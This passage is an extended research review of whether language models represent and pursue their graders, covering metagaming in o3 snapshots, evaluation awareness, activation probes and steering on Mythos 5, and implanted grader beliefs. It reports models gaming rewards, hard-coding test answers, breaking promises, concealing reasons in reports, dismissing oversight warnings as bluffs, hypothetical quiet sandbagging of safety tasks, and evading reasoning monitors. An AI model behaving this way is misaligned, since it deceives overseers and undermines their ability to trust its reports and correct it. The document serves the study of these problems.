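The most detailed account of how such reasoning develops concerns OpenAI's o3. Schoen, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, and Nitishinskaya, of OpenAI, studied snapshots of the model taken during a period of reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities. This came before any safety or alignment training, so any change they saw could not be a side effect of teaching the model to behave well under scrutiny.

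They ran the snapshots on alignment tests not used in training and analysed five of the tests closely. One tests whether the model falsely claims success on a software issue it cannot fix. In another, the model has to log readings above a permitted limit, though logging them honestly would hinder its goal. In a survey test, the model is asked for private answers that will determine its powers in a later deployment, then for a copy to give to a safety board that will deny upgrades to a power-seeking model. In a question-and-answer test, the model learns that a high score will keep it from being deployed. The fifth is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which deception may benefit the model.

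An automated monitor read the chains of thought and flagged samples that contained metagaming. The researchers also used narrower measures for individual tests, such as whether the model reasoned about oversight or about what the environment rewards.

Over this stretch of training, the share of samples in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, which were hard engineering tasks, so the model was not just learning to call everything an alignment test. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. The rise on engineering tasks probably matters more for the second premise, since those tasks are closer to what a capabilities run trains on.

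Some of the model's reasoning includes specific guesses about the grader. In the logging test, the model speculated that a language model might rate how believable its answer was, or that the environment might check for certain keywords. In the survey test, it wrote in one chain of thought that only the grade for this conversation matters. As training went on, the model considered a wider range of hypotheses about what the survey test rewarded, and it searched its environment for a grader more often.

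In the logging test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the share of samples with metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the rise did not happen just because the model was writing more and therefore mentioning everything more often.

In both versions of the question-and-answer test, the model is told that it is in an evaluation. Scoring above a threshold blocks deployment in the default version, and scoring below that threshold blocks it in the other. Several measures of test awareness rose over training in the default version, but none rose significantly in the other. Recognition of a test alone should not depend on which scores block deployment. A plausible reading is that the model deliberates about the test when doing well would block its deployment, and has little to deliberate about when doing well would get it deployed.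 Rates from tests built around such a conflict may therefore overstate how often the model reasons this way elsewhere.

The monitor may also have missed some cases. During training, the model came to use words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was judging it, which the researchers found only by extensive manual reading. These words were rare in early snapshots and became more common in later ones, where they also referred more often to something outside the scenario. The model also wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI" on the five tests. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but the model seems to use the name loosely for anything to do with deception, evaluation or alignment. This suggests that the model had some concept of an outside judge but only a vague idea of who that judge was.

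At this stage, misconduct did not always increase with reasoning about graders. The rate of misaligned actions rose in some alignment tests and stayed similarly high in others. In the survey test, it fluctuated and ended close to where it began. Successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very rare. In the survey test, at least, the second premise could hold even if the third, that the representation directs behaviour, did not.

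Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that metagaming in written reasoning has also risen in training runs more recent than o3's. They give no figures for those runs, so the detailed evidence still comes from one model and one company.

### Is "outside the scenario" a clear idea?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objects that the definition of metagaming rests on an ill-defined boundary. The definition counts reasoning about things "outside" the scenario, but any capable reader infers where a prompt came from. Someone who reads about two trains leaving two stations at different speeds knows that it is a school exercise and so ignores the possibility of signal failures, which nobody would call gaming the exercise. Similarly, a model trained on vast amounts of text can hardly miss that a story about a forbidden log entry and a single overriding goal is contrived. If the objection is right, some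 of the measured rise in metagaming may reflect models' improved reading.

Schoen's side of the dispute depends on what the model is reasoning about. Schoen and Nitishinskaya define metagaming so that it doesn't require a model to work out, or even ask, whether a prompt comes from training, testing or real use. If a model follows a user's instructions because a monitor might catch it disobeying, they consider that reasoning undesirable in all three settings, including real use, where there is no artificial setup to detect. Their definition excludes cases in which the scenario itself supplies all the available information about feedback.

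Schoen has also described where the reasoning appears, and the pattern is harder to reconcile with a pure reading-comprehension account. Very simple coding tasks and single-turn chats prompted almost none of it. Neither did a set of about 100 artificial scenarios in which a user explicitly permits something that would otherwise be alarming, such as deleting the user's own repository, with the exception of one that asked for a convincing phishing email for a training course. These scenarios are as artificial as those that do prompt the reasoning, so a model that merely noticed artifice should have commented on them too. Schoen's informal rule is to expect metagaming wherever it would have been useful to a model trained only on capability tasks with outcome-based rewards.

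The objection still has some force. When a prompt is explicit about an evaluation, as in the question-and-answer test, it is unclear how much of the model's reasoning about evaluators lies outside the scenario. By the end of the capabilities run, the researchers had trouble telling whether the model thought it was in an alignment test, because it used "training" and "evaluation" almost interchangeably. But the second premise doesn't depend on whether the grader counts as part of the scenario. A model that reasons about whether a language model will score its log for believability is representing a grader either way.

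### After alignment training

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also compared the model at the end of the capabilities run with the version of o3 that OpenAI released after safety and alignment training. The results differ greatly from test to test. On the impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% of samples to 58.3%. On the question-and-answer test, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

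On the logging test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to keep honest logs for the intended reasons, or it may have learned to keep them because it expects the grader to reward them, and to stop writing that reason down. Either would reduce both misconduct and visible metagaming, so these results don't show which happened. The researchers are working on ways to distinguish the two.

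Alignment training rewards good behaviour, and a model that already reasons about rewards can produce that behaviour by revising its guess about what the grader rewards. That may be a smaller change than acquiring new motives, which is some reason to suspect that training produces it instead. The coding and question-and-answer tests show that metagaming can survive such training and remain visible. Developers could penalise the reasoning directly, but the model might then just get better at hiding it.

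Written metagaming appears rare in real use. The researchers manually confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's responses. The samples involved different models, so the rates are not comparable.

### Test awareness in newer models

Other measurements give much higher rates in real use. Hsu and Arnesen tested whether six OpenAI models heed warnings when acting as agents, then compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations from anonymised Codex records. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases, according to a news report on the work, Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The real cases were chosen to match the test, so they involved warnings or restrictions that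 most coding sessions don't contain. That probably explains part of the gap between the real-use rates and 0.01%, though the two studies also counted different things.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported a still higher figure in December 2026. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网 on the institute's findings, gives the same figure. Considering the possibility does not mean the model believed it was being evaluated, much less that it knew what the evaluation rewarded.

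Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 comes from a stricter measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's activations examined transcripts of simulated audits, and a judge scored each transcript for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the activations linked the awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. It complains that Anthropic does not say how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The complaint is fair, because the link to a choice is still the judge's interpretation of the activations.

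The trend towards more test awareness is unlikely to stop by itself. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that look designed to test them. An environment that seemed realistic to earlier models can therefore look artificial to newer ones.

Sometimes a model recognises a test and then guesses how it will be graded. Anthropic reproduces a transcript in which Mythos 5 finds a prescription for warfarin, a blood thinner, at ten times the normal dose. A machine is due to dispense it, and no pharmacist is on duty. The model calls this a classic safety test. It says the test probably rewards noticing the danger, staying within its authority and alerting the right people, and it decides to act accordingly. Those are also reasonable things to do in a real emergency, so it is hard to tell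 from the outcome whether the guess about the grader mattered.

### Grader awareness that models do not write down

All the o3 measurements depend on what the model wrote, but a model may represent its grader without mentioning it. Reading the chain of thought is also becoming less dependable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

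Anthropic has therefore looked for grader awareness in activations. The card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a section on unwritten grader awareness in training transcripts, and the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers the subject at length. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of one model: Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 goes to a small number of trusted partners. For the June card, Anthropic analyzed grader awareness in another version of the model, and it warns that this version differs from the final one in ways that could change the results considerably.

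The researchers mainly used a *natural-language autoencoder*, which turns a model's activations at a given word or word fragment into a short English description. They generated descriptions for 50 random positions in the model's output from each coding episode and checked them for signs of grader awareness. A Claude model then read the descriptions that showed such signs, along with the transcript and a summary of the training environment, and decided whether the episode showed grader awareness that the model under study had not voiced.

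The second pass also separated *nominal* awareness, where the descriptions indicate only that a grader exists, from *exploitative* awareness, where they indicate that the model is considering how the grader will interpret its actions. Anthropic had already divided its coding environments by their risk of *grader hacking*, in which a policy exploits a grader that is itself a model. Both forms of awareness were considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and the exploitative form occurred almost nowhere else. Almost none of this awareness appeared in the model's own text.

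A separate investigation of Mythos 5 shows what a description can add. A coding agent was working in a repository whose history contained the finished reference solution, and no instruction forbade looking at it. The model's visible reasoning recognised a graded task and used the reference, but presented its choice as ordinary engineering. At the point where it justified the choice, the autoencoder's description read "reasoning that must appear as 'good engineering practice' not just 'matching the grader'". The model's final report to the user mentioned neither the reference solution nor the history. (Researchers came across the episode because a probe for boredom flagged it.)

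Anthropic cautions that the autoencoder can hallucinate, and that these descriptions alone show only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. The second pass has another weakness. The Claude model doing the judging saw a summary of the environment, which could have biased its judgments toward finding grader awareness in some environments more than in others.

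The researchers therefore tried a second method, *probes*, which does not depend on generated descriptions. A probe here is a direction in the space of activations. To find one, they recorded the model's activations at the end of a plain prompt saying that the assistant is writing code, and at the end of a version adding that it is in a training episode and that a language-model judge will grade its style. The difference in activations gives the direction. Other versions mentioned only a training episode, or added that the code would be graded on its correctness, that it would be graded on its style, or that its style exploits a language-model judge. After subtracting the average activation, they measured how closely the activations from the same 50 positions per episode aligned with each direction.

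The alignment was stronger in the high-risk environments than in the others. Within the high-risk environments, it was also stronger in episodes that the autoencoder method had classified as grader-aware. The second comparison is more persuasive, because a difference between environments could come from their subject matter alone. But a probe built from a few sentences may respond to other things those sentences share, such as the mention of a training episode.

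The researchers could not measure grader awareness with a third method, *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to a recognisable concept. Anthropic suspects either that its sparse autoencoders contain no suitable features or that its procedure for interpreting features missed them. Either could happen if grader awareness combines concepts such as training, judgement and another party's preferences. The failure means that nobody has isolated a single "grader" feature in this model, but it is not strong evidence against the other two methods.

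Different methods of measuring grader awareness may also disagree. Anthropic measured evaluation awareness, a simpler matter, in Mythos 5 using natural-language autoencoders, probes and direct questions to the model about how artificial a conversation seemed. All three gave higher readings for more suspicious scenarios, which suggests that they track something real, but the correlations between them across audit transcripts were small. Either evaluation awareness has several parts or some of the methods are poor, and measurements of grader awareness could easily have the same problem.

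Anthropic's measurements across training resemble the o3 results. In high-risk environments, both nominal and exploitative awareness rose during training. A monitor that read only the chain of thought, looking for references to nonexistent instructions or guidelines, also flagged more episodes as training progressed, but far fewer than the autoencoder method did. If the autoencoder method is even roughly accurate, studies that rely on written reasoning, including the one on o3, may miss much of the models' grader awareness.

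Nominal awareness rose more than exploitative awareness. For the second premise, there is therefore stronger evidence that models represent the existence of a grader than that they represent what it rewards. A policy needs information about what the grader rewards to choose between two patches, and the evidence that models represent this comes mainly from environments where a model does the grading. Anthropic also suppressed the representations to see whether the model's behaviour changed, which tests the third premise.

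Grader awareness was low in transcripts of the model's real use inside Anthropic, so it seems to depend on something about the training environments. To find out what, the researchers made training prompts look more like real use by rewriting the user's messages and swapping in parts of the software that surrounds the model in deployment. Grader awareness fell only modestly, which suggests that the model was also responding to other signs of training.

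## Whether beliefs about the grader direct behaviour

The third premise is that a model's beliefs about its grader change what it does. To establish this, researchers have to change those beliefs and see whether the behaviour changes with them, because evidence that a model holds a belief doesn't show that the belief affects its behaviour.

### What it means when a model says it wants reward

Some models write bluntly about reward. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, a snapshot from o3's capabilities training names evaluators and graders as its highest priority, above the user's instructions.

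Turner, revisiting the 2022 essay, explains that a statement such as "To get higher reward, I should do X" has at least four possible readings. The model may be using "reward" as loose shorthand for doing well. It may be repeating a pattern from pretraining text in which AI systems reason about reward. It may want reward as a means to some other end. Or it may value reward for its own sake, the only reading the 2022 essay argued against.

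The third premise holds if the model pursues reward, whether as a means or as an end, because a new belief about what earns reward would then change its behaviour. It fails if "reward" is only a figure of speech. If the model is repeating a borrowed pattern, the words may have no effect, or the model may act out the stereotype it has absorbed. Turner now gives this second possibility as one reason to think that models will pursue reward more often than predicted in the 2022 essay. Turner still predicts, however, that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a model that reliably prefers reward to finishing its task.

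Reading more transcripts doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Højmark and colleagues ran two of the o3 snapshots on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. The snapshots wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so some of those actions came without written reasoning about graders. When the reasoning appears, it often doesn't match the action that follows.

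Turner also points out that most reward hacking is weaker evidence of reward-seeking than people assume. A model that hard-codes the answers to unit tests has found an unintended solution, but it has not necessarily tried to increase reward for its own sake. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged Claude towards rewriting its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials. That result supports Turner's prediction about models' ultimate goals, but it has little bearing on the third premise, which requires only that a policy write what it predicts the grader will reward.

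*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes two ways to test whether a belief affects a model's behaviour. Researchers can look inside the network for something like an if-else statement that makes behaviour depend on the grader, or they can create a situation in which the belief is different and watch what the model does.

### Implanting beliefs about the grader

The obvious way to change a model's belief about its grader is to tell it, in its prompt, what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues found that models may not believe such prompts. One model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted the code that the user preferred. A model that sides with users to please a grader is seeking reward, but its output looks the same as a loyal assistant's.

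The researchers therefore changed the belief through *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains a model further on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that present a false claim as true. Earlier work found that claims implanted this way function much like real knowledge, affecting loosely related tasks and persisting under hostile questioning.

To implant a belief, the team first described a fictional world. In one world, OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher scores to list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, than to explicit for-loops. A language model broke the description into separate facts and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, totalling roughly 10 million tokens. The model under study then learned to predict this text, as in pretraining. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI acting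 on that information, because the model might have simply imitated the behaviour.

Implanting a single belief was inconclusive. If a model learns that the grader likes comprehensions and starts writing them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. The researchers saw a similar inference in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European Union law required comprehensions, the model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and it switched to comprehensions.

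Their solution was to set the grader against a rival authority, which makes the method *contrastive*. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and that users prefer for-loops. The other learned the reverse. Each authority got the same amount of text. Both copies then did the same coding tasks, and the researchers calculated

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate of comprehensions when users prefer them)

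A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero. The gap is negative if the model mainly serves users and positive if it mainly follows the grader. The team repeated the comparison with OpenAI's leadership in place of users, and with a fictional EU law that they expected to matter little. They also tested two other style choices: whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether code should handle errors gracefully or fail at once. None of these choices has a right answer, so a model has little reason to change its style except to follow somebody's preference.

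### How o3 changed during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four snapshots from o3's capabilities training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each snapshot, one for each combination of six pairings of authorities, three style choices and two directions. The copies then worked through 14 sets of coding tasks.

Later snapshots sided with the grader more. Averaged over all the tasks, the gap rose between the earliest and latest snapshots whether the grader was set against users, the leadership or EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when the researchers set those three against one another without the grader, so it is unlikely that training simply made the model more obedient to any authority it had read about. The researchers also considered whether later snapshots absorbed the documents better, or recalled them more often because they reasoned for longer, and concluded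 that neither could explain the rise.

The rise was clearest on short Python problems and on a task involving a broken promise. It was weaker, and for some pairings uncertain or slightly negative, on coding problems with a moral dilemma and on programming exercises that the model solved as an agent. The weaker result on the agentic exercises matters because they are closer to what a working programmer would ask for than short Python problems are. The researchers do not know why the rise was weaker there. The model may seek reward less on such tasks, or it may fail to recall the documents.

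The same method showed a much larger effect on honesty. In the promise task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it then needs to finish its work. One copy of each snapshot learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the opposite.

| Snapshot | Broke its promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty |
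|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early snapshot and by almost 70 in the late one. On a second task, in which the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, the effect was again small in the early snapshot and large in the late one.

The late snapshot was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change the second copy's behaviour. It kept its promise nine times out of ten, although the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. This is worrying because a developer who tested that copy would have seen an honest model and had no way of knowing that its honesty depended on a belief about scoring.

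These experiments are the best evidence for the third premise. The researchers invented the grader's preference for double quotes, so o3's earlier training cannot have given it a habit of satisfying that preference. The model had to connect a newly learned fact about the grader with the code it was working on. In one transcript, it explicitly recalls that the grader rewards single quotes and then uses them throughout.

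In that transcript, the model also didn't mention the documents' claim that OpenAI's leadership preferred double quotes. Part of the gap may therefore reflect which belief the model recalls during a coding task, rather than which authority it would choose if it recalled both. A model that has spent months on graded coding problems may easily recall facts about code graders and rarely think about what executives want. Its behaviour would still depend on its beliefs about the grader, as the third premise requires, but this would be a weaker kind of loyalty than deliberately choosing the grader over the developer. In a transcript from the promise task, however, the model recalls both preferences and still breaks its promise. The researchers picked both transcripts by hand.

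### How far to trust the measurement

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose loyalties they already knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority every time. For the grader-pleasing version, the gap between the grader and users was 81 percentage points. But on the three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, partly because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader.

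They also tested two reward hackers that Redwood Research had trained separately. Through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, these models had learned to pass unit tests by editing the test files. Such cheating could come from a narrow habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, gives the example of a model that marks every difficult test as "skip". If Redwood's models had learned only a habit of this kind, implanted beliefs about comprehensions should not have affected them any more than before that training.

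The reward hackers were more sensitive than the original models to beliefs about the grader. Averaged over the three rivals, the gap in the use of comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward hacker. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood already had the impression that its training had affected gpt-oss-120b more deeply than Kimi. Since the documents never mentioned test files, learning to cheat on tests seems to have made both models more inclined to satisfy graders in general, though Kimi only slightly.

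The main limitation is the choice of models. The o3 snapshots had no safety training, and o3 is now several generations old. The rising trend comes from a single training run. The original gpt-oss-120b partly addresses these concerns, because OpenAI released it for public use and it favoured the grader by 33 points even before Redwood's training. But that figure covers one style choice on short problems, and it may not carry over to honesty or to long projects.

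Implanting beliefs has other limits. Fine-tuning on 20 million tokens of invented text could change more than the model's beliefs, and the researchers did not broadly compare the models before and after. They had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. If the method found no gap in a future model, they could not easily tell whether the model was indifferent to its grader or the training had failed to implant the belief. More capable models might also notice that someone had altered their beliefs and hide the behaviour the test is meant to detect.

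None of this obviously explains the main finding, because a flaw in the documents that favoured the grader would have favoured it in every snapshot. The size of the gap at any one point is uncertain, but its increase over training is fairly good evidence that o3's behaviour came to depend more on what it believed about its grader.

### Suppressing grader awareness in Mythos 5

Anthropic studied the same question using *steering*, which means adding or subtracting a direction in a model's activations as it runs. The researchers derived three directions for grader awareness from contrasting prompts, as they had for their probes. One prompt mentioned only training and grading, and the other two said that the assistant is exploiting a language-model judge. As a control, the researchers used a pair of sentences about a train arriving at and leaving a station.

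They then suppressed each direction in Mythos 5 while it worked on coding tasks with a high risk of grader hacking, weakly enough to leave the quality of its writing almost unchanged. They measured three habits in how the model presents its work: flagging minor decisions as judgment calls, drawing attention to its own good conduct, and declaring that it has followed the user's instructions. Anthropic suspected that its graders had encouraged all three.

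Suppressing grader awareness made the habits less common. It also lowered the model's reward for its behaviour, and suppressing the direction that most specifically described exploiting a judge lowered it most. The model's solutions seemed to stay much the same in content and strategy, though the researchers did not measure this. They saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour.

The experiment shows that a current model's internal representation of a grader affects what it writes. But it mostly affected superficial habits, some of which Anthropic doubts are desirable. Grader awareness is also not the only cause of these habits. The edits that made training prompts look more like real use had only a modest effect on grader awareness, yet they also made the three habits less common and lowered the reward.

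Steering also doesn't show how the representation affects behaviour. Mythos 5 may think about what the judge likes and decide to mention its own honesty, or the sense of being graded may trigger a habit of mentioning honesty without any such thought. Subtracting the representation would weaken the behaviour in both cases. Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the grader present for both copies and varying only its preferences.

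Anthropic did not try the opposite experiment, strengthening grader awareness to see whether it leads to misconduct. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* reports a similar experiment on a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-27B. The steering direction came from pairs of prompts in which either an automated system or a human would evaluate the answer. Steering with it substantially affected how often the model stated falsehoods, hacked rewards and chose violent actions. The researchers replicated several of the results but say they aren't sure how to interpret them. One difficulty is that text about automated grading may be associated with many other things, including stories about machines that cheat.

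### A toy environment with a visible reward

The researchers who studied metagaming in o3 also built a very simple test, which they described in 2026. A stray block of data in the prompt contains a hint about what the grader rewards, and the model can follow either the hint or the instructions. The transcript in which o3 ignored a user's request for an odd number comes from a test of this type.

The late snapshot followed the hint more often than the early one did, and more often than OpenAI's released version of o3. It still followed the hint when the researchers encoded it in Brainfuck, a programming language designed to be almost unreadable. The model decoded the program step by step in its reasoning and then gave the number the hint indicated. A fixed habit of copying whatever appears next to the word "reward" could not have produced this behaviour.

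Telling the model that using the hint would be misaligned reduced the behaviour but did not end it. Warning it that humans would review its reasoning if it used the hint did not end the behaviour either. In some of these cases, the model concluded that the warning was a bluff because nobody could review such a large dataset.

The test has the weakness that led Højmark and colleagues to implant beliefs through training. A model that finds a strange block of data in a trivial task may conclude that the data is the real puzzle and that whoever wrote the prompt wants it solved. The researchers say the results show which interpretation the model leans towards and how that changes over training. The results do not show how the model would behave if it were certain about its reward.

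Readers also disagreed about the motive behind the behaviour. One commenter argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal would not reveal itself for a toy reward, so the model probably wants reward for its own sake. One of the researchers replied that the model may lose nothing by revealing itself. OpenAI went on to release o3, and a model might correctly expect that nobody would retrain it heavily over a trick in a toy problem. On this view the motive remains unknown, but the third premise does not depend on it.

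### Reflexes and flexible pursuit

If models seek reward this readily, it is surprising that they are so useful, because a model that treated every request as a graded exercise would waste time looking for an answer key that doesn't exist. Nostalgebraist, who criticised the concept of metagaming, has written about this puzzle at length. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, recorded its highest cheating rate for any public model when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in its standard setup. Yet nostalgebraist uses the model almost every day and has hardly ever seen it cheat.

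Nostalgebraist's explanation begins by distinguishing two possible results of training. A *reflex* is a behaviour that earned reward in training and now appears whether or not it still serves a purpose. *Flexible pursuit* of reward adapts to evidence, so if the model learns that a trick no longer works on its grader, it drops the trick and tries something else.

On this account, the odd verbal mannerisms of recent models are reflexes. Nostalgebraist describes explaining to Claude Fable 5 that a certain rhetorical flourish has the wrong effect. The model agrees, accurately explains why the flourish fails with this reader, and then uses it again. A model trying to please the reader, or a judge standing in for the reader, would have stopped using it.

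Breaking into computer systems to find an answer key requires pursuing a goal flexibly, because each failed attempt has to inform the next. Nostalgebraist accepts that models do this, and that they adapt to what they believe the grader wants, as Højmark and colleagues found. But Nostalgebraist claims that models may pursue reward flexibly only in situations that look like graded exercises, with a defined task and a score at the end, and show only reflexes elsewhere.

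Nostalgebraist offers an informal comparison in support. When Claude had to improve its work against a score from a language-model judge, it focused narrowly on raising the score and followed only the letter of the scoring rules. When nostalgebraist instead gave it the judge's written criteria as a guide, without scores, it applied them sensibly and produced better work. This is one person's experience, but it would be easy to repeat as a controlled experiment.

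Schoen disputes how much weight such experience deserves. Other heavy users report that models do hack rewards fairly often in everyday coding, and in Schoen's view the evidence that this behaviour is more than reflex has been growing across models. Schoen also says nobody claimed that models cheat all the time, so it isn't puzzling that they don't. When nostalgebraist answered that the argument was only about context, Schoen called this a much weaker claim than the original essay had seemed to make.

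*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, is the best-known account of the opposite experience. It describes models that cut corners, oversell their results and sometimes cheat. Greenblatt often leaves agents to work alone for long periods on very difficult tasks, and expects people who closely supervise a model on ordinary programming to see fewer of these problems. In Greenblatt's experience, cheating seems to become more likely as agents put more work into a task.

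Nostalgebraist reads Greenblatt's examples as reflexes too, because the models keep overselling even when the user plainly dislikes it. That is a reasonable inference about overselling, but it doesn't rule out that the models are trying to please someone other than the user. A model that expected an automated grader to read its final report and be impressed by confidence would also ignore the user's complaints, unless it thought the grader shared them.

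Good behaviour in everyday use is ambiguous for a similar reason. Nostalgebraist argues that some work, such as software design, is hard to grade, so Sol's helpfulness there must come from something other than reward-seeking. Schoen replies that developers routinely have one model grade another's work against a written list of criteria, and probably do so for software design. A commenter adds that when the criteria are complicated and hard to guess, the easiest way to score well may be to do what the user wants. A policy could therefore be helpful in design discussions because it believes helpfulness scores well.

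Everyday experience therefore supports nostalgebraist's description of how models behave better than it supports any explanation of why. The length of a task may also matter as much as whether it looks graded. Another commenter reports telling agents to keep working until several hundred tests passed. Hours later, the agents had disabled 15 tests as "impossible" and hard-coded the expected answers to 10 others. The commenter saw little of this when giving frequent instructions. A long unsupervised task that ends when the tests pass resembles a training exercise both in its length and in looking graded.

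### An observation that would separate them

To distinguish a reflex from flexible pursuit, researchers would need to change what the model believes the grader rewards while holding everything else constant. The coding-style experiments do this for preferences that were new to the model. They show that some models are capable of flexible pursuit, but not whether it explains the habits users complain about.

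A direct test would apply the contrastive method to one of those habits, such as drawing attention to one's own good conduct, which Anthropic found in Mythos 5. One copy of a released model would learn that graders reward such remarks and users dislike them, and the other would learn the reverse. Both would then work on requests taken from real use, with no visible tests or scores.

If the habit is a reflex, the two copies should make such remarks equally often. If the model is pursuing reward, the copy that believes graders reward them should make more, and if it is trying to serve users, the other copy should make more. Under Nostalgebraist's account, the copies should differ on tasks that look graded and hardly differ in ordinary conversation. Schoen's position fits better with a difference in both settings, though perhaps a smaller one in conversation. The researchers would also have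 to ask each copy what graders reward during the same kind of work, because two copies that had forgotten the documents would also make the remarks equally often.

Turner has proposed a stricter test for a different claim, that a model optimizes reward. To pass, a model would have to choose reward without a finished task over a finished task without reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The preference would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the model would have to interfere with the reward process itself, for instance by tampering with it or deceiving whoever assigns the reward. The o3 snapshots did not show this. A model that switches to double quotes because it thinks a grader likes them still writes working code and does not interfere with the grader.

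### When a model gives up part of its score

Behaviour that lowers a model's own score would be harder to reconcile with the third premise. In an invented example, a developer gives a model two matched sets of coding tasks, scored the same way, and describes one as safety research and the other as research on making models more capable. The model completes 50% of the graded items in the capabilities set but only 30% in the safety set, and it does not say that it held back. A model might object to some of the safety tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitors.

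A model that cared only about its score should complete the same number of items under both descriptions. If a model completed fewer under one, the most natural reading would be that something else, such as an ethical doubt, influenced it strongly enough to reduce its score. That would rule out the idea that beliefs about the grader control everything a model does, but it would be compatible with the third premise, which claims only that such beliefs have some influence.

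The result could also reflect reward-seeking if the model guessed that whoever grades work on evading monitors wants to see reluctance. But that belief would give the model good reason to refuse openly, because a grader can reward a refusal only if it notices one. Quietly doing less makes more sense if the model expects a grader to penalise both refusal and full cooperation, or if it isn't thinking about the grader at all.

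With the newest models, written reasoning might not show which explanation is right. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that Astra-class models could evade monitors of their reasoning, though so far the evidence comes largely from tests in which the company told them to. OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. According to the AI news site Transformer, Astra mentions evaluations in its reasoning much more often than Sol did, and because it writes down less of its reasoning, its awareness of being tested may be higher still.

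Researchers could also use the contrastive method here, teaching one copy of the model that graders reward finished safety research and another that graders reward caution, and then repeating the comparison. If the first copy completed as many safety items as capabilities items, its beliefs about the grader would have outweighed any doubts. If it still completed fewer safety items, something other than those beliefs would be influencing its behaviour.

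## Whether grader-directed reasoning is search

A model can adjust its behaviour to suit its grader without searching. A copy of o3 that had learned that the grader favours double quotes, for example, may simply have recalled this and typed them without considering an alternative. The fourth premise, that the policy searches, holds only if the policy considers alternatives.

### The three parts of a search

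A policy searches internally, in the sense the premise requires, if it comes up with at least two candidates, evaluates them by predicting how the grader would respond, and chooses what to submit based on that evaluation, so that a different evaluation would have led to a different choice. The candidates can be full patches or rough plans, and the policy can take them one at a time, as when it drafts a patch, expects a low rating and writes another.

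Suppose the bug-fixing model submits a patch with a long comment. It may do so from a learned habit, because training rewarded long comments, regardless of what it believes about the judge. It may instead reason that the judge likes long comments and therefore write one. This is *one-step inference*, which uses a belief about the grader but involves only one candidate. The third possibility, and the only one that is a search, is that the model drafts patches with no comment, a short comment and a long comment, predicts ratings of 5, 6 and 8, and submits the patch with the highest predicted rating.

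Changing what the model believes about the judge can expose a habit, because a habit would persist. But inference and search would both respond to the new belief, so the experiments with implanted beliefs don't show whether the fourth premise is true. A better test would use patches for which the general rule gives the wrong answer. For example, suppose a patch disables a test and a long comment would have to mention this. A policy that follows the rule will write the comment anyway, while a policy that predicts the rating of each draft should leave it out.

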